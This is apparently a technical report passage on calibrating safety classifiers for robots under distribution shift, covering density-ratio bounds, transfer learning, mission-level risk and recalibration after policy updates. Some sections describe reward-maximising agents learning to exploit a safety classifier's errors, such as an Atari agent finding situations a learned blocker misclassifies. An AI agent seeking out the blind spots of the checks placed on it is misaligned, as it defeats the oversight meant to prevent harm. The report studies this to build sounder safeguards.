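Experts can also disagree about what is safe. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate suspected region from each person's flags and checking whether it contains about a 1 − alpha share of the other person's error states. If both regions do, engineers can pool the data. If not, they can treat a state as unsafe when it lies in either region, which keeps the robot within both people's limits but leaves it less room to move. Two experts can agree and still be wrong, because both may overlook the same danger.

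## Does the bound hold where there was no simulated data?

The umbrella algorithm's bound applies to unsafe states from the same distribution as the calibration set. If the robot meets the same kinds of unsafe state in different proportions, a weaker bound can still follow. If it meets a kind that the calibration set could never contain, no bound follows without a further assumption about the real terrain.

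### Harmless and harmful changes

The limit on the false negative rate still holds if unsafe states become more or less common, because the rate is calculated only over unsafe states. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) studies classifiers that may leave some cases undecided. Its guarantee also holds when class proportions change, as long as the distribution within each class stays fixed.

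A change in the mix of unsafe states can push the false negative rate above alpha. In the earlier example with three kinds of ground, 2% of unsafe states were on gravel, 8% on tilted slabs and 90% on loose rubble. With alpha at 10%, the classifier accepted gravel and slabs as safe. If the unsafe states in the building are 10% on gravel, 40% on slabs and 50% on rubble, the same classifier has a false negative rate of 50%. If they are all on rubble, its rate is zero. The robot's choices can also change the mix, such as when a new policy takes it over slabs more often.

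### The density-ratio bound

Let u(x) be the density of unsafe states in calibration, as before, and v(x) their density in use. U(A) and V(A) are the shares of unsafe states that the classifier accepts in calibration and in use. If no unsafe state is more than B times as likely in use as in calibration, then v(x) ≤ B·u(x) everywhere, and

V(A) = ∫_A v(x) dx ≤ B·∫_A u(x) dx = B·U(A) ≤ B·α.

The confidence level is still 1 − delta, because only the last step depends on the calibration sample. In the example with three kinds of ground, B is 5 and alpha is 10%, so the bound is 50%, exactly the rate the classifier reached.

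To keep the rate in use at or below 5%, the engineer has to calibrate at 5%/B. The table gives the minimum number of unsafe calibration states at delta = 5%. The last column comes from the example with two normal distributions and assumes that the engineer knows them exactly.

| B | Alpha in calibration | Minimum unsafe calibration states | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 36% |
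| 2 | 2.5% | 119 | 48% |
| 5 | 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 598 | 72% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 86% |

B is hard to establish from data. If none of 1,000 unsafe calibration states is on ice, the engineer can be 95% confident only that ice accounts for less than about 0.3% of the calibration distribution. If ice accounts for 3% of unsafe states in use, B is at least 10 and could be infinite.

An infinite B doesn't always mean a high error rate. In the two-normals example, suppose the mean score of unsafe states rises from 0 in calibration to 0.5 in use. The ratio v(x)/u(x) then grows without limit as the score rises, so B is infinite and the bound is useless. Yet at the threshold of 1.645, the false negative rate rises only from 5% to 12.6%.

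Limiting the average squared ratio gives a usable bound here. If M is the average of (v(x)/u(x))² over the calibration distribution, then V(A) ≤ √(M·α) by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. In this example M is about 1.28, so the bound is 25%. M is also infinite if some unsafe states that occur in use never occur in the calibration distribution.

### A terrain type missing from the simulator

Suppose the Prague robot's classifier uses two measurements, the slope of the ground in degrees and its roughness in centimetres. Its score is 3 − 0.1·slope − 0.2·roughness, and it accepts scores above 1. The simulator contains the first four kinds of ground in the table, but no mud.

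| Ground | Slope | Roughness | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete floor | 0° | 0 cm | 3.0 | Safe |
| Gravel | 5° | 4 cm | 1.7 | Safe |
| Tilted slab | 20° | 1 cm | 0.8 | Unsafe |
| Loose rubble | 15° | 12 cm | −0.9 | Unsafe |
| Deep mud in a cellar | 0° | 0 cm | 3.0 | Safe |

Mud gets the highest score in the table because it is flat and smooth. If 20% of the unsafe states in the building are on deep mud, and the classifier accepts 5% of the others, its false negative rate is

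0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%.

Calibrating at 1% instead of 5% would lower this only to 20.8%, because the classifier would still accept all the mud.

B is infinite here because the bound compares unsafe states in use with unsafe states in calibration, and the calibration data has no unsafe states on flat, smooth ground. The simulator covers such ground thoroughly, but only with concrete floors, which are all safe.

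No training method can avoid this problem using only the simulated data. For example, one building might have a thin film of mud that the robot can cross, and another might have deep mud that traps it. The simulated data are the same for both buildings, so the trained classifier is too. If it classifies mud as safe, it makes false negatives in the second building. If it classifies mud as unsafe, it makes false positives in the first and also classifies every concrete floor as unsafe, because the two measurements don't distinguish mud from concrete.

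### Reweighting the calibration states

When the distributions overlap, engineers can correct for a different mix by giving each calibration state the weight w(x) = v(x)/u(x). In the example with three kinds of ground, an unsafe state on gravel or a slab has a weight of 5, and one on rubble about 0.56. The false negative rate in use is then the weighted share of calibration states that the classifier accepts.

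To preserve the guarantee for finite samples, the engineer can keep each calibration state with probability w(x)/B and discard the rest. The remaining states follow the distribution in use, so the umbrella algorithm applies to them without change. Of the 1,000 calibration states in the example, this keeps all 20 on gravel, all 80 on slabs and about 100 of the 900 on rubble.

On average, one in B states remains, so when B is 5, obtaining 59 takes about 295 states, almost as many as the 299 that the density-ratio bound requires. But reweighting sets the threshold for the actual mix of unsafe states instead of the worst mix that B permits, so it can leave more safe states in the region.

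This requires knowing the weights. An engineer can estimate them by training a second classifier to tell simulated unsafe states from real ones and converting its output into a ratio. But an engineer with enough real unsafe states to estimate the weights well could calibrate on those states directly.

Unlabelled real states are enough under one assumption, that a state with given measurements is equally likely to be unsafe in the simulator and in use. Let η(x) be this probability, p_sim(x) and p_use(x) the densities of all states, and π_sim and π_use the shares that are unsafe. Then u(x) = p_sim(x)·η(x)/π_sim and v(x) = p_use(x)·η(x)/π_use, so

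w(x) = (p_use(x)/p_sim(x)) · (π_sim/π_use).

The second factor is the same for every state, and the engineer can find it by requiring the weights to average 1 over the unsafe calibration states. The simulator's label errors can violate the assumption. The mud also violates it, because η is zero for flat, smooth ground in the simulator but not in the cellar.

Errors in the weights weaken the guarantee proportionally. If the true weight of some accepted states is twice the estimate, the false negative rate can reach twice alpha. Reweighting does not work for terrain with no unsafe calibration states.

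### Neyman-Pearson transfer learning

Transfer learning uses plentiful data from one setting, the source, to improve a classifier for another, the target. Here the source would be the simulator and the target the real terrain. Kalan and Kpotufe (2023), in *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*, worked out how much this can help under the Neyman-Pearson criterion. They assume that the class with the capped error rate has the same distribution in both settings. For the robot, that would mean that only the distribution of safe states can differ between the simulator and the real terrain.

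This assumption rules out the shift that could push the rate of accepted unsafe states above alpha, so the benefit is a lower false positive rate. Very different sources can also be useful under this assumption. In the two-normals example, suppose safe states have a mean score of 2 in the simulator and 3 on real terrain, while unsafe states have a mean of 0 in both. The best threshold for alpha = 5% is 1.645 in both settings, so the rule learned in the simulator is also the best one on real terrain. It rejects about 9% of safe states there, compared with 36% in the simulator.

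Kalan and Kpotufe's main result concerns the excess false positive rate, which is how far a classifier's rate exceeds the best achievable one. Up to a constant factor, no method can guarantee an excess below

min{Δ + (d/n_S)^(1/(2ρ)), (d/n_T)^(1/2)}.

n_S and n_T are the numbers of safe examples from the source and target, and d measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. Δ is the excess that would remain with unlimited source data. The transfer exponent ρ describes how slowly improvement on the source leads to improvement on the target. Halving the n_S term takes four times as much simulated data when ρ = 1 and 16 times as much when ρ = 2.

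The paper also gives a method that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors without requiring the values of ρ or Δ. The method trains one classifier on each set of safe examples and chooses the source classifier unless it does clearly worse on the target data.

The method allows the capped error to exceed alpha by a tolerance that shrinks as the number of examples from the capped class grows. For a very simple family of classifiers with d = 3, the formula requires about 76 million unsafe states to give a 95% chance that the error exceeds alpha by no more than one percentage point.

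Kalan and Kpotufe also consider cases where the distributions don't fully overlap. They allow only classifiers that assign every state outside the range of the capped class to the other class. This is reasonable if that range is the same in source and target. For the robot, this restriction would mean labelling a state safe because no unsafe state in the simulator resembled it, which is how the classifier accepted mud.

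*Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe, 2025) later presented a practical algorithm. It trains many classifiers with different weights on the source data and keeps those whose error on the capped class is close to alpha. It narrows these to the ones that do nearly as well as the best on the target's rare class, then picks the one with the lowest error on the source's rare class.

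The experiments used 50 target and 2,500 source examples of the rare class, which was heavy rain, loan default or one of two artificial classes. The table shows the average share of rare cases each method missed over ten runs. Alpha was 10% for loan default and 5% elsewhere.

| Data | Source only | Target only | Transfer algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, first group of nearby locations | 40% | 29% | 26% |
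| Heavy rain, second group of nearby locations | 22% | 26% | 18% |
| Heavy rain, United States and Africa | 70% | 40% | 37% |
| Loan default, older and younger borrowers | 83% | 83% | 57% |
| Artificial data, source identical to target | 42% | 60% | 45% |

The algorithm avoided the large errors that a misleading source can cause. But all the examples of the capped class, about 4,000 in each case, came from the target, which for the robot would mean about 4,000 real unsafe states.

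Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, dropped the assumption that the capped class has the same distribution in use as in the simulator. Their theorem uses a function φ(ε), the highest false negative rate that any available classifier can have in use if its rate in the simulator is at most ε. Both rates are calculated with a smooth penalty instead of an error count. If unsafe states are at most B times as likely in use as in the simulator, φ(ε) is at most B·ε, so the density-ratio bound is a special case.

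In the robot's terms, the theorem limits the false negative rate in use to the smaller of two quantities:

- α + 2ε_T, where ε_T shrinks with the square root of the number of real unsafe states;
- φ(α′ + 2ε_S), where ε_S shrinks in the same way with the number of simulated unsafe states, and α′ is alpha or, if necessary, a higher limit that the algorithm finds for the simulator.

If the simulator lacks a type of terrain, φ may be too large to help, leaving only the limit based on real unsafe states. With alpha at 5% and 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 85,000 real unsafe states in any case, even for the simplest family of classifiers. The error rate may then still exceed alpha by up to 4.4 percentage points.

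In experiments on heavy rain, Kalan and colleagues used only 40 target examples per class, far too few for the theorem, and set the error limit, alpha, to 10%. With a related source, the algorithm kept the capped error close to this limit, while training on the target alone let the error exceed it by more. With an unrelated source, the algorithm did about as well as training on the target alone.

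An engineer with 40 real unsafe states could also train a score on simulated data and use the umbrella algorithm to calibrate it on those 40 states. Forty are enough for alpha = 10% at delta = 5%. The guarantee then holds even if the simulator is unrealistic, provided the 40 states are a fair sample of the unsafe states that occur in use and were not used in training.

Calibrating on real states would also reveal the problem with mud. If 20% of real unsafe states are on mud, a sample of 40 will almost certainly include some of them. The threshold then rises to 3.0, the highest score the classifier can give, so the robot is not allowed to drive anywhere. To move again, it needs a measurement that distinguishes mud from concrete, such as colour from a camera.

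### Extending the region step by step

A robot can also collect real data at the edge of its safety region, if there is a known limit on how quickly safety changes. Suppose the robot topples when its stability margin falls to zero, and this margin changes by at most 2° for each degree of slope. A measured margin of 30° on a 10° slope then guarantees that slopes below 25° are safe. If the robot drives onto a 20° slope and measures a margin of 22°, the guarantee extends to slopes below 31°.

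Gaussian processes apply this idea to noisy measurements. A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function from measured points, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from them. A cautious robot enters a state only if the prediction is still safe after allowing for this uncertainty.

Schreiter and colleagues combine a Gaussian process classifier with an entropy criterion for picking informative new measurements. They designed the method for machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines and tested it on holding up an inverted pendulum. They bound the probability of failure rather than the false negative rate.

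*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) extends a set of safe policies instead of a set of states. A policy is safe if the expected total cost of a run, for example the number of collisions, is at most d. The method starts from policies already known to be safe, which may come from a simulator or demonstrations. According to As and colleagues, it is unrealistic to ensure safety without such prior knowledge.

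The algorithm first runs the safe policies about which its model of the robot is most uncertain. Each run reduces the uncertainty and can make further policies eligible. After a fixed number of runs, the algorithm switches to maximising the reward. A new policy joins the safe set if it is close enough to a policy π′ already in the set:

(highest plausible cost of π′) + (largest extra cost from the difference) ≤ d.

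For two policies whose actions differ by a small amount a at every step, the extra cost is

T·a·(L_c + T·C·L_f/σ).

T is the number of steps in a run, C the highest possible cost per step, and σ the size of the random disturbances. L_c and L_f limit how fast the cost and the robot's motion can change. With T = 100, σ = 0.1 and the other three constants at 1, the rule allows actions to change by only about 0.00005 when a policy is 5 below the cost limit, so expansion can be extremely slow. As and colleagues also offer a practical variant that works with camera images, and report significantly fewer violations on standard benchmarks.

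A smoothness assumption about the real terrain takes the place of the missing simulated data. This assumption is plausible for the robot's pitch on a gradual slope, but it fails where a slab suddenly tips or a dry crust over mud gives way, and the engineer cannot predict either event from earlier measurements on firm ground. If the engineer sets the limit on the rate of change too low, the mistake may become apparent only when the robot fails.

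### Refusing unfamiliar states

A simpler remedy is to require that, before the robot may enter a state, the state resemble the simulated ones as well as have a high score.

Rava and Gang's undecided cases don't serve this purpose. Their classifier has two thresholds and leaves states that score between them undecided, which catches ambiguous states. But mud scores 3.0, as high as the safest concrete floor, so the classifier would accept it.

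A familiarity test could measure a new state's distance to the nearest simulated state or use the one-class support vector machine from the work on demonstrations. It has to compare the new state with all simulated states, safe and unsafe. If it counted a state as familiar only when there were similar unsafe states, it would keep the robot off concrete floors, where the simulator has no unsafe states.

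Familiarity alone therefore doesn't limit B for unsafe states. A limit does follow if, for given measurements, a familiar state is no more likely to be unsafe in use than in the simulator. If familiar states are also at most B′ times as common in use as in the simulator, the false negative rate is at most

B′·(π_sim/π_use)·α.

If B′ = 2 and unsafe states make up 40% of states in the simulator and 20% in use, the engineer has to calibrate at 1.25% to stay within 5%. The frequency of unsafe states matters again because this bound is based on the density of all states.

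The mud violates the condition because the robot can't distinguish it from a familiar concrete floor. Adding a camera could make mud look unfamiliar, but each extra measurement can also fall outside its familiar range in an ordinary state and make the robot refuse. If each of ten independent measurements falls within its familiar range 95% of the time, all ten do so about 60% of the time, so the robot refuses about 40% of ordinary states.

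### A theorem that uses the opposite coding

A theorem in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a classifier with "no false positives and a controllable false-negative rate". Its positive class consists of feasible cases, meaning starting conditions from which at least one policy can keep the system safe for all time. A false negative is therefore a feasible case that the classifier calls infeasible. If "infeasible" counts as unsafe, that error is a false positive in this report's terms, and the theorem rules out the dangerous error of calling an infeasible case feasible.

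The proof relies on the fact that, in a system without randomness, one safe run proves a starting condition feasible, while a failed run doesn't prove it infeasible, because a better policy might have succeeded. For this reason, So and colleagues train the classifier on a mixture in which a share m of the examples comes from a list of conditions already proved feasible and the rest comes from runs of the current policy. An infeasible condition can never produce a safe run, so it never receives a positive label, and the ideal classifier gives it a score of exactly zero.

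For a condition on the proven list, let p be the probability that the current policy stays safe. The ideal classifier labels the condition feasible at threshold β if

p ≥ β − (1 − β)/ζ,

where ζ is (1 − m)/m times the ratio of the condition's density in the current runs to its density in the list. If m is one half and the two densities are equal, ζ is 1. With β at 0.5, the classifier is then right even if the current policy always fails there. With β at 0.9, the policy has to succeed at least 80% of the time.

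The zero applies to the exact solution of the training problem, but a network trained on a finite sample can give an infeasible condition a high score. The theorem has no sample size, alpha or delta, so it doesn't limit how often this happens. The training objective also doesn't depend on the classifier's output for conditions that neither source produces, so that output is arbitrary, as it is for mud.

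The theorem doesn't cover random dynamics either, such as those of a slab that tips on only some crossings, and So and colleagues leave such systems to future work. Even a correct "feasible" label means only that some policy would be safe, which may not be the one the robot is using.

In simulated tests, the complete method learned policies that covered over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than the best existing method. It did so by deliberately training on conditions that the classifier labels infeasible, which is harmless in a simulator but could wreck a real robot.

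## What does the bound mean for a robot that acts many times?

A classifier can keep its false negative rate below 5% and still let a robot enter an unsafe state on almost every mission. The robot's chance of completing a mission safely also depends on how common unsafe states are, how many states it enters, and which states its policy leads it to.

### Unsafe states among those labelled safe

When the classifier labels a state safe, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the state is actually unsafe. If π is the share of all states that are unsafe, F the false negative rate and G the false positive rate, then

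Pr(unsafe, given the label "safe") = πF / (πF + (1 − π)(1 − G)).

Suppose that 30% of states are unsafe, F is 5% and G is 20%. Out of 1,000 states, the classifier accepts 15 of the 300 unsafe ones and 560 of the 700 safe ones, so 15 of the 575 accepted states, or 2.6%, are unsafe. If the robot enters 100 accepted states, each drawn independently, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − (1 − 0.026)^100, or about 93%.

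The same classifier gives very different results on other terrain:

| Unsafe share of all states | Unsafe share of accepted states | Chance of at least one in 100 independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33% | 28% |
| 30% | 2.6% | 93% |
| 60% | 8.6% | Over 99.9% |

False positives also matter here. If the classifier accepted 5% of each class at random, 30% of the accepted states would be unsafe, the same share as with no classifier.

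### Steps that depend on one another

Real steps aren't independent, because 100 successive readings may all come from one slab. If the classifier wrongly accepts the slab at one reading, it will probably accept it at the next. In the extreme case, all 100 readings are right or wrong together, and the chance of entering an unsafe state is 2.6% instead of 93%. Dependence can also raise the risk. If every route to the goal crosses two or three wrongly accepted slabs, the robot enters an unsafe state on every mission.

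By the union bound, the chance of entering at least one unsafe state is at most the sum of the chances at each step, however the steps depend on one another. Here the sum is 2.6, which is uninformative as a bound because a probability can never exceed 1. The sum is still the average number of unsafe states entered per mission. Both results assume that the chance at each step really is 2.6%.

The union bound is useful when the chance that an accepted state is unsafe is small at each step. To keep the risk of a 100-step mission below 5%, at most 0.05% of accepted states may be unsafe. Solving Bayes' rule for F gives the required alpha, and the sample-size formula gives the minimum number of unsafe calibration states. The table keeps π at 30%, G at 20% and delta at 5%.

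| Mission risk over 100 steps | Alpha | Minimum unsafe calibration states |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.37% | 800 |
| 5% | 0.093% | 3,207 |
| 1% | 0.019% | 16,046 |

This would hardly change if the steps were independent, since the 5% row would still require 3,127 states. Delta doesn't grow with the number of steps, because the engineer sets the threshold only once. But if that calibration was unlucky, the threshold is too lenient on every mission.

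A guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets requires less data. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) combines conformal prediction with a simulator to tune warning systems for drivers and robot grippers. The method needs as few as 1/alpha examples, or about 1,070 for the 5% row.

The table also assumes that the classifier still accepts 80% of safe states at the stricter limits, which requires a score that separates safe from unsafe states very well. With the scores from the two-normals example, a mission risk of 5% requires an alpha of about 0.002% and at least 140,000 unsafe calibration states. The classifier then accepts less than 2% of safe states.

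### A policy that finds the classifier's errors

These calculations treat the states the robot enters as a fair sample of the accepted ones. A learning algorithm that maximises reward can break this assumption, because some wrongly accepted states may offer a high reward. In the pallet experiment, for example, the unconstrained search found fast crossings in which the robot hit the ground too hard.

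In the example with 1,000 states, the classifier keeps the robot out of 285 of the 300 unsafe states and lets it into the other 15. Suppose these 15 are slabs on the shortest route to the goal. A policy rewarded for distance will learn to use them. If the robot spends 40% of its steps there, 40% of the states it enters are unsafe, rather than 2.6%. The false negative rate is still 5% over all 300 unsafe states, but it is 100% over the unsafe states the robot now tries to enter. The density-ratio bound is also 100%, because each of the 15 slabs is 20 times as common among unsafe states during use as during calibration, and 20 × 5% is 100%.

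Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, saw an agent exploit such errors in a video game. A person watched a learning agent for four and a half hours and blocked its catastrophic actions. The group then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions and chose a threshold intended to prevent false negatives. In Pong and Space Invaders, where they had chosen catastrophes that were easy to recognise, the network blocked every one. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more varied ways, the network reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but the agent still found situations that the network misclassified.

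The Pong network even stopped an agent that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Reward-seeking is therefore dangerous only if the agent can reach situations that the classifier gets wrong. Saunders and colleagues suggest that people label more examples whenever the agent's behaviour starts to change.

Another approach is to lower the reward for risky actions. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier during exploration to estimate the probability that a state-action pair leads to an unsafe state. They end a run early if this probability exceeds a threshold, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. The penalty discourages the agent from approaching dangers that the classifier recognises, but it is small in a wrongly accepted slab, where the predicted risk is low. Zhang and Guo derive how large the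 multiplier must be, assuming that predicted risk rises steadily along an unsafe run, but their theorem doesn't limit the classifier's error rate.

### Calibrating on whole runs

Engineers can avoid counting steps by calibrating on whole runs of the policy the robot will use. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents such a method for a robot that navigates by camera. A neural network estimates from each image whether the robot can take its next action and still stop safely. If the estimated danger reaches a threshold, a backup policy, such as braking, takes over and the run ends.

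The user chooses the largest acceptable probability, ξ, that a protected run becomes unsafe. Calibration has four steps:

1. Run the policy without protection from random starting points in a simulator.
2. From each run that becomes unsafe, keep only the image at the first unsafe state.
3. Compute an upper limit r on the share of unprotected runs that become unsafe, and an upper limit m on the share of first unsafe states that the classifier misses. Each limit may fail with probability delta/2.
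4. Choose the most permissive threshold for which r·m ≤ ξ.

The proof compares a protected and an unprotected run that start from the same point and are identical until the backup policy takes over. The protected run can become unsafe only if the unprotected run would have reached an unsafe state and the classifier misses the first such state. The probability of this is the share of unprotected runs that become unsafe multiplied by the miss rate on first unsafe states, which is at most r·m. So with probability at least 1 − delta, the risk per run is at most ξ, regardless of the run's length or how its steps depend on one another.

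This requires far less data. Since r is never above 1, a miss rate of at most 5% on first unsafe states keeps the risk per run at or below 5%. The umbrella algorithm can guarantee that miss rate at delta = 5% with 59 independent unsafe runs, compared with the 3,207 unsafe states in the earlier table.

Park and colleagues tested the method in AI Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces where the robot had to avoid furniture. They trained the classifier on 500 runs of up to 100 steps and calibrated it on another 20,000, with ξ at 10% and delta at 1%. The navigation policy supplied with the simulator was safe in only about 30% of runs, so about 14,000 calibration runs would have provided an unsafe state. After allowing for sampling error, the classifier could miss about 13% of these states.

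The protected robot stayed within the limit but reached its goal less often. It exceeded the limit with a fixed threshold of 0.5, and also with a threshold equal to ξ when ξ was 3%. Using the estimated rates without a margin for sampling error worked about as well as the full method but lacks its guarantee.

The paper defines the first unsafe state in two ways. The main text uses the first state outside the safe set, which could be the collision itself, while the proof uses the first state from which the robot can no longer stop safely. Implementations should use the proof's definition, because a warning at the moment of collision comes too late to prevent it.

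False alarms also accumulate over a run. The robot never switches back from the backup policy, so a single false alarm ends the mission. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, 63% of otherwise safe 100-step runs would end early. Feldman and colleagues, who also calibrate on one error state per run, compared ways to reduce false alarms. They repeated the comparison 20 times, with 25 new unsafe flights each time. Warning systems built from both safe and unsafe flights gave fewer false alarms than systems built from only one kind of flight, and all the systems kept to the chosen miss rate.

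The theorem assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is false for a slab that tips on only some crossings. It also covers only simulation, since Park and colleagues explicitly leave out the step from simulation to reality. Finally, it assumes that the policy stays fixed after calibration.

### Recalibrating after a policy change

If the learning algorithm changes the policy, the first unsafe states change too. Calibrating on runs of the new policy can reveal the errors it exploits. If the new policy often leads the robot to the 15 wrongly accepted slabs, they will make up much of the new calibration set and raise the threshold. The next round of learning may exploit other errors, so the engineer has to calibrate again.

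*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how badly a calibration from an old policy can fail under a new one. A system is safe as long as its position is at or above zero, but the engineers' model has the direction of the control's effect wrong. Under the old policy, the system always moved away from zero and every run was safe. The engineers took an error bound for the model that held in 90% of these runs and designed a new controller to tolerate errors of that size. The new controller pushed in the direction that the model predicted to be safe, but the system crossed zero in every run, and the error bound held in none of them.

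In an earlier paper, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), the same group had studied a car whose movements change where a pedestrian walks. The car stays outside a circle around the pedestrian's predicted position. The radius has to be large enough that the pedestrian stays inside the circle for the whole run in at least 90% of runs. In each round, the group runs the current policy 1,000 times, recalculates the radius and adds

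margin = β · (largest change in the car's controls),

where β limits how strongly the pedestrian's path responds to the car.

With this procedure, the pedestrian stayed inside the circle in at least 90% of simulated runs. This share fell to almost zero when the group kept the first calibration throughout, and also in the early rounds when they recalibrated but left out the margin. In a second test, with 200 calibration runs per round, quadcopters had no collisions even without the margin, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

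The margin can become too large to be useful, because the constant that corresponds to β in the 2026 paper grows exponentially with the length of a run. An engineer could add a similar margin to a classifier's threshold if a policy change left the same runs unsafe and raised the score of each unsafe run's first unsafe state by only a limited amount. But on rubble, a slightly different steering angle can take the robot onto a different slab, where the score is much higher.

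Without such a margin, the engineer has to calibrate each new policy before using it. For a risk of 5% per run at delta = 5%, this takes at least 59 fresh unsafe runs, or about 118 runs overall if half the unprotected runs fail. To keep delta at 5% across 20 updates combined, the engineer can allow 0.25% for each, which raises the minimum to 117 unsafe runs per update, or 2,340 for all 20. Unsafe runs become rarer as the policy improves, but the classifier can then miss a larger share of them. If only 10% of unprotected runs fail, the classifier can miss half of those and still keep the risk at 5%.

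These numbers are manageable in a simulator, but on a real robot every unsafe run may cause damage. Testing the robot with its protection switched on is less destructive. If 59 independent runs all stay safe, the 95% upper limit on the risk per run is just below 5%. But a robot with a true risk of 2% has only a 30% chance of passing this test, and failing it doesn't provide a new threshold with a guarantee.

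*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) reuses data from a policy already known to be safe. An engineer may not know how the ground will respond to an action, but does know how likely each policy is to choose it. The method therefore estimates the new policy's risk by weighting each old outcome by the ratio of its action's probability under the new policy to that action's probability under the old one. A cap on this ratio limits how far the new policy can depart from the safe one.

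Prinster and colleagues start close to the safe policy and loosen the cap only while every setting tried so far meets the limit, with an allowance for estimation error. They do this because choosing the boldest policy whose estimated risk looks acceptable would favour policies with underestimated risks. They tested the method on tasks such as designing biological molecules, not on robots. Over a robot's run, the ratios for successive actions multiply. Even if each ratio is at most 1.05, the product can reach about 130 after 100 actions, and a few old runs can then dominate the estimate.

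### What the backup policy must do

A warning helps only if the backup policy can still keep the robot safe. The backup therefore determines which states count as unsafe, as it did in the turbine experiments of Hans and colleagues. On a dry floor, a robot moving at 1 metre per second stops within 25 centimetres if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. On a wet floor, where it can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre. At that speed, a state half a metre from a wall is safe on the dry floor but unsafe on the wet one, even if the camera image is the same. If the brakes or the floor change, the engineer has to relabel the calibration states and set the threshold again.

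Some guarantees allow the backup to act only after errors have occurred. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) requires the policy to be "eventually safe", meaning that after enough errors it can return to a situation where its predictions are more reliable. The guarantee then limits how often predictions fail in the long run. This can suit a legged robot that misjudges the height of a step, keeps its balance and checks its prediction afterwards, but it doesn't protect a robot that a single fall can destroy.
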